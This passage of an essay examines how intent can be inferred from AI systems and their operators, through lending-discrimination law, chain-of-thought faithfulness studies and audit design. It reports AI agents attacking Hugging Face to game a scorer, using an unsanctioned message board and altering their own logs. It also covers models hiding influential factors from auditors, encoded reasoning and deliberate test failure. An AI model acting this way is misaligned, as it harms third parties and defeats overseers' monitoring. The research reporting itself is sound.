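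Testing more scenarios won't help if the agent behaves differently when examined. Arghal and colleagues warn that a system with harmful goals could behave well, or deliberately fail a safety test, when that serves those goals. They therefore also trained probes, small programs that decode information from a model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the maze and some planned moves, and the agent's actions broadly matched them. This evidence comes closer to showing the beliefs that the subjective definitions require, but so far it comes from one fairly small model in a simple world.

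### The Functional Intentionality Test

Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, want to measure how far a system behaves like an intentional agent in general. Their Functional Intentionality Test (FIT) gives it 0 to 4 points on each of five dimensions:

- **Purpose:** its behaviour is organised around a stable objective.
- **Foresight:** it anticipates the later consequences of its actions.
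- **Volition:** it starts actions that go beyond the prompt.
- **Temporal commitment:** it keeps to a plan over time and through interruptions.
- **Coherence:** its steps and explanations fit together and serve its ends.

The FIT score is the average of the five. A system that scores below 1 is at level 0, and levels 1, 2, 3 and 4 start at scores of 1, 2, 3 and 3.6. Evaluators would score a system by giving it planning problems and jobs that require several tools, and by disrupting its work.

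Chiappetta and Mahari imagine a system that drafts and revises contracts for a lawyer with little supervision. They rate it at about 3.0, or level 3. They recommend having the lawyer approve important clauses and limiting the system's freedom to make changes. They argue that developers can lower a system's level, for example by giving it less memory or fewer chances to act unprompted.

The paper calls FIT "a measurement proposal, not a validated benchmark". Its thresholds are provisional, and nobody has established whether different evaluators would give the same scores. A system might also imitate intentional behaviour during the test without showing it in use.

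The average can also mislead. A system that pursues its plans stubbornly but rarely anticipates their consequences loses points for poor foresight, although it may need more supervision for that reason. Chiappetta and Mahari recommend restricting such systems, but applying that recommendation requires reading the separate scores. FIT also doesn't address what a system intended on a particular occasion. Agent 1 and Agent 2 could get the same scores on all five dimensions, although only Agent 2 set out to deprive the residents of credit.

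### Imitation and conduct

A sceptic can object that all these tests measure an imitation of intention. Language models learn from text by people who had intentions, so we would expect them to write what someone playing the banana game would write. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that such models have the intentionality or agency people attribute to them.

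*LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length* (2025) makes the doubt more concrete. It describes a method for making a model write a coherent passage whose words also encode an unrelated hidden text. A reader might take the passage for a sincere opinion, although the hidden text constrained the choice of each word. Even ordinary generation depends on a random draw at every step. This is a good reason not to infer an aim from fluent text alone, but it is a weaker objection to tests of whether behaviour changes systematically with the outcome.

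The usual reply is that courts can't observe people's intentions either. In the English murder case *R v Moloney*, which Ashton quotes, the trial judge told the jury that "you cannot take the top of a man's head off" to see what he intended, so they had to decide from what he did, what he said and the circumstances. Ashton adds that crows make tools for later use and that the law already ascribes crimes to companies, so intent may not require a human mind.

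The comparison with courts is only partly convincing. Jurors know from their own lives that people have intentions, so they only ask which one the defendant had. Whether a language model has intentions at all is disputed. Ashton also notes that people can judge what another person must have known, but can't rely on that ability with software, which comes in many designs and often lacks common sense.

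An examiner may be able to rerun an AI agent's decision with one fact changed, which a jury cannot do with a human defendant. This requires the provider to have kept the model version, instructions, memory and records of what the agent's tools returned. Repeated runs could then show whether the agent's choice depended on the outcome. That would be enough to predict what the agent might do next and to restrict it, whether or not its intention was genuine. It would not be enough to blame the agent as one would a person, but it could be evidence about the agent's owner, who would find it harder to claim not to know what the agent was set to do.

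## What the people behind the system intended

A loan classifier has no aims, so any intention behind a refusal belongs to the people who built it or chose to use it. Explanations of its decisions reveal little about what those people wanted, because people with different aims can end up with identical models.

### Two banks with the same rule

Suppose two banks, Alder and Birch, both use the rule from the earlier sections, which refuses people with a sufficient income and a short credit history only if they live in district A. Everyone in district A belongs to one ethnic group, and nobody elsewhere does. At Alder, a manager added the district because he wanted fewer customers from that group. At Birch, a learning algorithm derived the rule from records of past defaults, and nobody noticed that it used the district.

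Both banks refuse the second applicant, and both can truthfully tell her that she would have got the loan with an address outside the district. If they compare her with the same applications, they also get the same SHAP values. The software computes these explanations from the rule, her application and the comparison data, none of which shows what the manager wanted.

Evidence helps an examiner choose between two accounts only if it is more likely under one than under the other:

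odds of intent after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | intent) / P(evidence | accident)

If she already knows the rule, any explanation computed from it is equally likely under both accounts, so the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change.

Often, though, she doesn't know the rule until an explanation reveals it, and the rule can be evidence of intent. Suppose she first puts the odds that someone meant to exclude the group at 1 to 9, and thinks a person with that aim would produce such a rule 90% of the time. If residents of district A repaid as reliably as everyone else, a learning algorithm might produce it only 10% of the time. The rule would then be nine times as likely to come from a person with that aim as from the algorithm, and the odds would rise to 1 to 1. If the residents defaulted more often, the algorithm might also produce the rule 90% of the time, and the odds would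 stay at 1 to 9. The explanation can therefore be circumstantial evidence of intent, but its strength depends on the repayment records.

An examiner who has the training data and code can also retrain the model. If the district doesn't reappear, somebody probably added it by hand. If it does, the data could have produced it, though this doesn't clear a manager who chose the data knowing what it would produce.

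Explanations can also change what people know. Suppose Birch's compliance officer reads the second applicant's explanation in March and reports it to the board, which keeps the rule because it reduces losses. Birch can no longer claim that nobody noticed. The explanation is now evidence about the board, as a letter of complaint would be, but it still doesn't prove anything about what anyone wanted before March.

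### How the law grades states of mind

Birch's board knows about the exclusion but may not want it, and the law often treats knowing about a result differently from wanting it. Ashton explains that criminal law ranks states of mind, and more serious crimes usually require a higher-ranked one. The Model Penal Code, a template that many American states have adapted, ranks four states of mind.

| Grade | Meaning | Example at a bank |
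|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The person's "conscious object" is to cause the result | A manager adds the district to keep the group out |
| Knowledge | The person is aware that the result is practically certain | The board learns that the rule shuts out members of the group, and keeps it to reduce losses |
| Recklessness | The person is aware of an unreasonable risk and takes it | The board hears that addresses can reveal ethnicity, and launches the model without testing it |
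| Negligence | The person misses a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed | Nobody considers what an address might reveal |

Below all four is strict liability, which requires proof of the harm but not of any state of mind.

Purpose does not require hostility. Ashton cites an English case from 1960 about a man who bribed a mayor in an attempt to expose corruption. The court found that he still intended to corrupt a public official, because people intend the means they choose as well as the end. By the same reasoning, a manager who keeps an ethnic group out because he thinks its members repay less often intends to keep them out, even if all he wants is profit. Refusing to look is not a safe defence either, since courts have sometimes treated wilful blindness to a fact as knowledge of it.

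People rarely admit to a discriminatory purpose, so courts infer it from circumstances. In *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* (1977), the US Supreme Court said courts could consider how heavily a decision falls on one group, its historical background, the events leading up to it, departures from the usual procedure, and what the decision-makers said or wrote at the time. If Alder's manager had skipped the bank's normal model review, that would count against him, and an email giving a discriminatory reason for skipping it would be stronger evidence.

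Rejected alternatives can also be evidence of intent. In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), the Supreme Court held that if workers showed that another hiring test would serve the employer equally well without a similar racial effect, this would be evidence that the employer was using its own test as a pretext for discrimination. If Birch's data scientists had offered the board an equally accurate model that didn't use the address, the board would have to explain why it turned the model down.

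Continuing after a warning is good evidence of knowledge but weaker evidence of purpose. Massachusetts once gave military veterans priority for civil service jobs, which overwhelmingly benefited men. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court held that legislators' awareness of this was not enough to prove unconstitutional discrimination. Proof required showing that theychose or reaffirmed the policy at least partly "because of", not merely "in spite of", its effect on women. Birch's board could say that it kept the rule to reduce losses, in spite of its effect on the group. That would be much less believable if the board had an equally profitable alternative.

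### Discrimination by intent and by effect

American law calls intentional discrimination disparate treatment. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral-looking practice disproportionately harms a protected group without adequate justification. The Supreme Court recognised it in employment law in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The difference between Alder and Birch matters much less in a disparate impact claim, because the claimant doesn't have to prove either bank's motives.

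The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), the main federal statute for credit, forbids discrimination based on race, sex and other characteristics. For almost fifty years, its implementing rules, Regulation B, included an "effects test". Under this test, a practice with a disproportionately negative effect could be unlawful without any intent to discriminate, unless it met a legitimate business need that less harmful means could not reasonably meet as well.

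The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for these rules, removed the test in April 2026. Its *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) permits neutral criteria unless they act as proxies "designed or applied with the intention" of advantaging or disadvantaging people based on protected characteristics. The next table shows how federal law applies to the two banks under the CFPB's reading of ECOA.

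| What happened | Personal loan under the old rule | Personal loan under the new rule | Home loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder's manager added the district to exclude the group | Unlawful | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| Birch's algorithm learned to use the district, and nobody noticed | Unlawful unless justified | Lawful | Unlawful unless justified |
| Birch's board found out and kept the rule | Unlawful unless justified | Depends on why the board kept it | Unlawful unless justified |

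Home loans differ because the Fair Housing Act also applies to them, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that it covers disparate impact. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) predicts that the change will matter most for credit cards, personal loans, some car finance and some business loans. It adds that state laws against disparate impact remain in force.

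The last row is uncertain because the new wording doesn't define intention. The word "applied" suggests that a bank can break the rule by keeping a model it did not design to discriminate. In discussing punitive damages, the CFPB also calls reckless disregard for the law a form of intentional behaviour. An applicant could quote this against Birch's board, but a court could just as easily follow *Feeney* and require more than knowledge.

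The CFPB argues mainly from the wording of the statutes. The Fair Housing Act forbids people to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race, which describes a consequence, but ECOA contains no such phrase. The CFPB also fears that the effects test pushes lenders to consider race in order to avoid unequal results. Opponents reply that Congress wrote ECOA soon after *Griggs* and that a 1976 Senate report left courts "free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices". Mondaq's *Advocacy Groups And Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* (2026) describes their claim that ECOA's phrase "on the basis of" is the same effects-based language that the Supreme Court used in *Griggs*. The Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA allows disparate impact claims. According to the CFPB, two federal appeals courts have accepted such claims with little analysis, and two more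 have assumed without deciding that ECOA allows them.

Many commenters on the proposal warned that intent is especially hard to prove when AI makes the decisions. The CFPB answered that liability for effects could burden AI developers and users, and that any gap was Congress's choice anyway. It also declined industry requests to declare that statistical imbalances alone can't establish intentional discrimination, leaving that question to the courts. Statistics and explanations can therefore still be evidence of intent, but applicants now have to prove intent, which is what such evidence shows least well. The CFPB has also changed what it looks for. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) notes that the agency told Congress it was focusing on direct evidence of intentional discrimination.

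The new rule took effect on 21 July 2026. Two advocacy groups and two companies that test lending models had already sued in Washington, D.C., but did not ask for a preliminary injunction to block it. The parties will exchange written arguments until 12 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB's Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward* (2026). Rouzer (2026) announced a second lawsuit in Massachusetts on 29 October in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. The rule was still in force in early November, when Legal 500's *Fair Lending Groups Challenge CFPB's Regulation B Amendments* (2026) called its future uncertain.

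### Whether opaque models hide intent

Bathaee (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, argued that legal tests of intent, which were developed for human conduct, fail when nobody can understand or predict a model. If a black box finds a harmful strategy on its own, its developers and users may not have foreseen it, let alone wanted it, and a court may find that nobody had the required state of mind. Bathaee proposed relaxing the tests for systems that are more opaque or less supervised.

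Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein argued in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018) that algorithms could make discrimination easier to detect than it is among human decision-makers. Human decisions are opaque too, they argued, since a loan officer can lie about why she refused someone, or may not know. People who build an algorithm have to specify what it should predict, which inputs it may use and which data it should learn from. If the law makes them keep records of these choices, an examiner can check each one and see what happens when she changes it.

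For loan models, Kleinberg and colleagues seem closer to the truth. An examiner can find out that someone gave Birch's model the address, or retrain it without the address and compare the results, without understanding every calculation inside it. She could do neither with a loan officer. Bathaee's worry is more serious for agents that devise new strategies after deployment, because their developers may never have made a choice that corresponds to the harm.

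But Kleinberg and colleagues' argument depends on having the records. If Birch has deleted its training data and old versions of the model, an examiner has little more than the finished rule and can't use it to tell Birch from Alder. Even complete technical records may show that a developer included the address without showing why. Alder's manager could have put it on an ordinary list of inputs and waited for the algorithm to use it. Proving his purpose would take emails, testimony or a suspicious sequence of events.

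In *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a "Black Hole" for Human Agency*, Kim (2023) warns that calling AI "unexplainable" can mislead people who are judging whether existing liability law is adequate. She considers it a bigger problem that many people's actions contribute to a single harm.

### Liability without proof of intent

A more radical solution is to stop asking what anyone intended. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, fear that laws which depend on intent could give immunity to anyone who uses AI in place of a person. They propose that the law presume, where necessary, that AI programs intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions. Where a human's liability would depend on purpose, knowledge or recklessness, they would instead require the people who design, maintain and use the AI to take reasonable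 care. If the law already sets a higher standard, as it does for a fiduciary managing someone's money, they would apply that standard to AI as well.

Ayres and Balkin argue that the law often considers a person's state of mind in order to protect human freedom. In the United States, for example, a public figure who sues for defamation must prove that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Without this protection, people might be afraid to say true and valuable things. A language model has no such fear and no political liberty to protect. If it produces a false list of crimes, Ayres and Balkin would treat it like a defective product and ask whether its designers took reasonable care in choosing training data, filtering outputs, testing and warning users. A person who deliberately prompts it to produce defamatory material and then publishes the result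 would still face the ordinary rules, because that person has intentions.

The standard of reasonable care dates back at least to *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), which Rane (2024) discusses in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*. A man built a haystack near his neighbour's property. The neighbour repeatedly warned him that it could catch fire, and he replied that he would chance it. After the haystack caught fire, the court rejected his defence that he had honestly used his own best judgment, and held him to the standard of a prudent person. Rane also stresses that a reasonable person is not the same as an average person, who may occasionally text while driving. Birch therefore could not excuse itself just by showing that most banks don't test what their models do with addresses.

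This approach makes explanations more useful in court. If changing the address on a few hundred applications would have exposed the problem, a counterfactual shows what a cheap, reasonable test would have found. Birch could then be liable for not running that test, whatever its staff intended. Alder's manager would be no better off, since a lender that discriminates on purpose has also failed to take reasonable care.

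The proposal is easier to defend for compensation than for punishment. Ashton describes a 1961 English decision, *DPP v Smith*, which held that a person intended a foreseeable result if it was the natural consequence of his action. The law soon abandoned this objective test because it blurred the line between murder and manslaughter. Presuming intent could similarly make it harder to distinguish a careless bank from a bigoted one. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, suggest a more selective approach, with factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose. Their approach would not make the system a legal person.

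Australian courts already hold companies liable for some harmful systems without proof that anyone intended the harm. In *Productivity Partners v ACCC* (2024), the High Court of Australia upheld findings of unconscionable conduct against a company that had removed controls from its enrolment process. Those controls had protected unsuitable or unwitting customers from running up large debts for no benefit. Mondaq's *When Systems Decide* concludes from this case that a company can be liable if harm was reasonably foreseeable and it removed or failed to maintain safeguards. It suggests that the same reasoning could apply to an AI model that predictably treats vulnerable customers harshly and offers them no human review.

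That seems plausible, but the case did not involve AI, and a company that removes a working safeguard is easier to condemn than one that never thought of having one. *Productivity Partners* would be a stronger precedent against Birch if the bank had employed staff to check every refusal in district A and then dismissed them to save money. As in the Trivago case, the regulator would have to prove what the company's system did to consumers, but not that its managers meant to harm them.

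### Records that bear on good faith

Under any of these standards, a bank may want to show that it acted in good faith, meaning that it made an honest effort to follow the rules and their purpose. Its records of what it chose, tested, heard and changed might establish this, but its explanations of the system's decisions won't.

The first thing to examine is the objective the developers chose. A model trained to predict repayment has a different purpose from one trained to copy past loan officers, whose prejudices it may learn. Early drafts, rejected models and minutes can show whether developers considered this. Choosing repayment does not prove good faith, since Alder's manager could have chosen it too, but a bank would find it hard to defend copying loan officers it already suspected of bias.

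Test records should show what the bank tested, when, and who saw the results. A bank may hesitate to run tests because a bad result proves that it knew about the problem. One group commenting on the CFPB's proposal pointed out that Congress amended ECOA in 1996 to encourage lenders to test themselves and correct what they find. Several others asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders may still estimate the demographic makeup of their applicants to check for discrimination. The CFPB declined, saying the necessary guidance would be too detailed for a regulation. This was unhelpful, because a lender that doesn't record ethnicity can hardly look for ethnic disparities without estimating it.

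Warnings include complaints, audit findings and explanations such as the one Birch's compliance officer read in March. Their importance depends on who received them and what those people did next. A bank can reject a warning in good faith if it investigates and has sound reasons, preferably written down at the time. Reasons that first appear after a lawsuit begins deserve less trust.

Finally, the bank should record every change to the model and the reason for it. If Birch drops the address but the retrained model uses the applicant's nearest branch in the same way, the change achieves little. Birch can still show good faith by testing the new model and fixing that problem too. Removing the address from the explanations but not from the model would be strong evidence of bad faith.

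If the courts strike down the CFPB's new rule, whether a bank has to pay could also depend on these records. *ECOA's Safe Harbor*, in the National Law Review, explains that ECOA protects lenders for anything they do in good-faith conformity with an official CFPB rule, even if a court later finds the rule invalid. It adds that the meaning of "good faith" and "conformity" is uncertain. Birch could claim this protection for the months before March, when nobody knew about the district, but would find it harder to claim for the months after. Alder could not claim it at all if its manager's purpose became known, because the new rule still forbids intentional proxies.

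## When a language model states its own reasons

Suppose Birch replaces its fixed rule with a language model, which reads each application and writes "approve" or "refuse". The second applicant has sufficient income, a short credit history and an address in district A, and the model refuses her. Birch can ask the model why, and it might answer that her credit history is too short. This answer reads like a loan officer's statement of motive and is much easier to understand than a table of SHAP values, but it may leave out what produced the refusal.

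### Before and after the answer

A language model writes one small piece of text at a time, and each piece becomes part of the input for those that follow. If Birch asks for a reason after the refusal, the reason the model gives can't have caused the refusal. The model's input now includes its decision, and it writes text that fits. It may still draw on some of the computation that led to the decision, but nothing guarantees this. A different model that had read only the file and the decision could often write the same reason.

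A chain of thought is text in which the model reasons before it answers, so it can influence the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes how Lanham and colleagues tested this influence in 2023. They cut chains of thought short, paraphrased them or inserted mistakes into them, and checked whether Anthropic's Claude models changed their answers. How much the answers depended on the text varied considerably from task to task.

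A chain of thought can't explain an answer it doesn't affect, but even one that affects the answer can be incomplete. If Birch's model reasons at length about credit history while the address also influences its decision, editing the text about credit history may well change the decision. The text would then pass Lanham and colleagues' test even though it leaves out the address.

### Planting a cue

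Researchers test for omissions like this by planting a known influence. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a cue that points to a wrong option, such as the supposed opinion of a Stanford professor. If the model switches to that option, they check whether its text mentions the cue. A model that switches on 40 of 100 questions and mentions the cue in 10 of those 40 has a faithfulness rate of 25%, because the other 60 questions don't count.

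Turpin and colleagues used this method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, the correct answer to every worked example in the prompt was (A). This and similar cues reduced the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by as much as 36%, but the explanations gave other reasons for the wrong answers and almost never mentioned the cue. On questions about social groups, the explanations also justified stereotyped answers without mentioning the stereotype. Both models are now obsolete, and neither was trained to reason at length, as later models are.

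Models trained for long reasoning still often fail to mention what changed their answers. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues tested two such models with six kinds of cue. When a cue changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The chains of thought that omitted the cue tended to be longer, so length is not a sign of completeness. Chen and colleagues also trained models in settings where exploiting a cue earned a reward. The models learned to exploit it but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

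Young repeated the test in 2026 on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, using 498 questions and the same six kinds of cue. The cues changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Faithfulness ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained very little of the difference. The next table shows results for the five text-based cues under two methods of judging the chains of thought.

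| What the cue claimed | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Keywords first, then three other models |
|---|---|---|
| The model had chosen this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question gives this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

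The two tests can disagree when the cue is a professor's opinion. The keyword search accepted any chain of thought that contained a phrase such as "the professor believes". Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the answer depended on the cue, so it could reject a text that mentioned the professor but argued for the answer on other grounds. This stricter test is the right one for questions of motive, because a text can mention a fact without giving it as a reason. But the test relies on another model's reading, and Young did not check the judgments against human ones.

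These scores also don't establish whether models became more honest between 2025 and 2026. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Chen and colleagues' test and 74.8% in Young's, but Young attributes the gap to more explicit cues, a broader definition of acknowledgment and possible updates to the model.

An applicant would probably see even less than these rates suggest if the bank sent her only the model's final answer. A keyword search found the cue in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but in only about 28.6% of the final answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its chains of thought and in none of its answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the cue's influence and suppress it. That may be too strong, because nobody had asked them to list their influences, and a multiple-choice answer can be short. The omission has the same effect on the applicant whether or not Young is right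 about its cause.

How much an examiner should conclude from an explanation that omits the address depends on how often the model mentions the address when it uses it. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that Birch's model used the address against an applicant. If the model mentions the address in 25% of the cases in which it uses it, and never otherwise, an explanation that omits it lowers that chance only to 7.7%. If the model mentions it in 90% of such cases, the chance falls to 1.1%. She won't know which rate applies. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. An explanation that names the address is therefore much better evidence that the model used it than an omission is that it didn't.

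### When honesty about a factor costs points

An examiner can also test whether part of a prompt influences a model's output without asking the model. In *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026) replace parts of a prompt with blanks and check whether the output still has a property such as toxicity. Because a language model can respond differently to the same prompt, they compare how often the property appears over repeated runs. Birch could blank out the address in one file, run each version 20 times, and compare the results.

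Doing this for every factor in every file would be expensive, so an auditor might ask the model which factors mattered and check only some of them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* that this can reward a model for leaving a factor out.

In their set-up, the model answers a question and then rates each factor's importance from 0 to 1. A factor's true influence, Δ, is the probability that replacing it changes the answer. The auditor replaces it *n* times, observes the share *D* of changed answers, and deducts (*p* − *D*)² points, where *p* is the model's rating. The average deduction is

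(*p* − Δ)² + Δ(1 − Δ)/*n*

The first part is zero if the rating is honest. The second part is due to chance, and the model can prevent it only by avoiding the check.

Suppose replacing the address changes the answer half the time, and the auditor tries three replacements. The answer can't change in exactly half of them, so an honest rating of 0.5 always has some loss, 0.083 on average. If she mostly checks the factors that the model rates highly, a rating of 0 goes unchecked and has no loss. If she chooses factors without looking at the ratings, a rating of 0 has an average loss of 0.333 whenever she checks it, so the honest rating is better.

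Giving the model a bonus for each reported factor that a reviewer verifies doesn't help, because the model can then gain by exaggerating factors that had no influence. Zhang and colleagues recommend choosing which factors to check independently of the ratings, or at least choosing a fixed share of them that way. They tested these rules on a program that always picked the ratings with the best expected score.

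| How the auditor chooses factors | Honest ratings | Influential factors rated 0 | Exaggerated ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the ratings | 63.1% | 36.9% | 0% |
| In proportion, with a bonus | 36.5% | 0.4% | 63.1% |
| Independently of the ratings | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The program was less honest than the first row suggests. Rating every factor 0 carries no penalty under that rule, so the program can't score better any other way. The 63.1% of ratings that count as honest seem to belong to factors that had no influence, which would mean that the program hid nearly every factor that did.

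Reserving 10% of the checks brought honest ratings back to about 98%, but that share won't always be enough. Suppose two factors each change the answer half the time, and the auditor can check one of them with three replacements. Honest ratings lose 0.083 on average, while rating both factors zero loses 0.333 times the reserved share, so honest ratings lose less only if that share exceeds 25%. With ten replacements, a little over 9% is enough. Zhang and colleagues probably needed less because many factors in their data always or never changed the answer.

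The researchers also tested five real models, three from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from DeepSeek, on 200 problems from each of four benchmarks. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the models' ratings scored 0.965 for school arithmetic (GSM8K), 0.783 for questions that draw on several paragraphs (HotpotQA), 0.709 for questions about social bias (BBQ) and 0.458 for yes-or-no questions with a list of evidence (StrategyQA). When the researchers printed the expected reward beside each possible report, the models nearly always chose the zeros under the first rule and the honest report under the third. The models adapted much less when the researchers only described the rule.

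There is little sign that these models hide factors to escape an audit unless someone spells out the advantage of doing so, but they still misreport what influenced their answers. On the bias questions, they often understated the influence of identity. On one HotpotQA question, removing any of the ten paragraphs changed the answer, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash named only one as important. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a failure of introspection rather than concealment.

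Some apparent misreports may come from the test itself. In one problem, Helen does badly on the mathematics questions in an interview and John does well, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro correctly answers that John is good at maths. It rated gender's influence on its answer as 0, although changing gender changed the answer. The researchers' template swaps such attributes between the two people. If the swap made Helen the one who did well, the correct answer changed too, and the result can't be used to tell whether the model is prejudiced. An auditor of Birch's model would have an easier task, because moving an applicant to another district doesn't change her income or credit history.

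### Looking inside the model

Reading chains of thought may also become less useful as models change. In September 2026, OpenAI said that the reasoning of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, had become harder to monitor. Results from older or smaller models may therefore overstate how easily the newest ones can be monitored. Young also cites work by Roger and Greenblatt showing that models can encode reasoning in text in ways that human readers can't interpret. But Baker and colleagues argue that an incomplete chain of thought can still be very useful for monitoring dangerous behaviour, because it needs to reveal trouble often, not describe the whole computation. That standard is reasonable for safety monitoring but too low for clearing a lender of discrimination.

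Researchers can also examine the internal activity that produces the text. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced which internal features of Claude 3.5 Haiku contributed to its answers. When the model added 36 and 59, one path estimated the sum while another computed its last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the standard school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. That method also gives 95, so nobody could have told from the explanation alone that the model had computed the sum differently.

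In another case, the researchers gave the model a calculation that was too hard for it and an answer the user claimed to have found. The text looked like an ordinary calculation, but the trace showed that the model had worked backwards from the user's answer to find an intermediate result that would produce that answer. Researchers use planted cues to look for this kind of omission, but here the trace also showed how the cue entered the reasoning.

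Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. It also works on a simplified replacement for the model, and an expert has to interpret the features. A bank that rents its model from a provider may not have the access needed to try the method. A trace could show the examiner that the address contributed to a refusal, but she could also learn that with less work by changing the address in the file. The trace would be worth the effort if she needed to know how the address mattered, for example whether the model treated it as a sign of ethnicity.

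### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

Investigators have already had to infer a motive from such text in a serious case. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given them computer-security tasks from the ExploitGym benchmark, which scores results automatically. None of the tasks called for attacking another company.

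METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports on a six-day investigation at OpenAI by two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research. They relied mainly on more than 70,000 messages and files that about 1,200 agents had exchanged on a message board the agents were not supposed to have, and on about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and unedited chains of thought. About 700 agents had joined the attack.

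METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it, and less to steal answers. Many of them had impossible tasks and knew it. The investigators had AI agents tag the transcripts of 100 participants that joined during the busiest hour, allowing more than one tag for each. The tagging agents marked 97 participants as interested in the scorer, 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts, and 21 as interested in helping fellow agents. When they had to name one main motive, they chose the scorer for about 60% of participants and solutions or transcripts for about 30%.

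These figures are less reliable than they look. METR did not have time to inspect the classifications in detail and considered the two main motives hard to separate. The tagging agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and could not rule out that it had lied. Most transcripts were also missing some activity, and in about 7% the agents had altered the record of their own actions, though the only alterations METR found were small, obvious tests.

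The general conclusion has better support because the agents' actions fit what they wrote. They had been working on ways to fool the scorer for days before the attack. One agent that coordinated much of this work hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the programs in its tasks, and it seemed to lose interest after others found no connection. This resembles a behavioural test of intention, but METR adds that the agent's transcript ended soon afterwards, so it may have run out of budget instead.

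The chains of thought are also more credible than a reason given to an auditor. The agents expected the scorer to read the record of their actions, and at least a fifth of them showed a clear interest in tampering with it. They showed little interest in changing their reasoning, apparently because they did not expect the scorer to read it. METR suggests that this may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their chains of thought. The agents often wrote things that counted against them. One observed that the attack was outside the intended scope, then decided to continue because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. A court would treat such a note from a person as good evidence of knowledge.

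The agents thought the scorer would check whether they had solved each task in the intended way, but OpenAI had not implemented that check. This doesn't undermine METR's account of their motive, since people also act on false beliefs. A counterfactual explanation of the scorer would have shown that the agents' method made no difference to the result, but not why they cared about the method.

METR could not run the experiment that would have helped most, which was to give the agents full details of the scorer and see whether they still attacked. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had deactivated after the incident, and the investigators could not query it. Their inference is reasonable for the group but much less certain for any single agent, particularly because METR found that many had only a vague hope of discovering something useful. METR calls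 its answers preliminary.

### People misreport their reasons too

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a test in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right. When asked for their reasons, none mentioned its position, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often infer their own reasons from general ideas about what is plausible, much as an observer would. Similarly, the models that Turpin and colleagues misled with the position of the right answer did not mention that cue in their explanations.

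People may still know their reasons for other decisions. Someone choosing among identical stockings has no sensible reason to report, but a loan officer who has just compared an applicant's credit history with a written standard probably knows that she did. K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that people report their thoughts more reliably while they work on a task than when they explain themselves later. This is one reason to prefer a chain of thought to an explanation given after the answer, although a model's text may not record its thinking the way a person's spoken thoughts do.

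Given how unreliable people are, demanding more of software may seem unfair. Zerilli and colleagues argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that requiring an account of a system's inner workings applies a double standard, because we accept a judge's reasons without examining her brain. They would ask AI systems for the kind of reasons that people give one another. Górski's argument that a borrower should get legal grounds instead of a table of weights has a similar basis.

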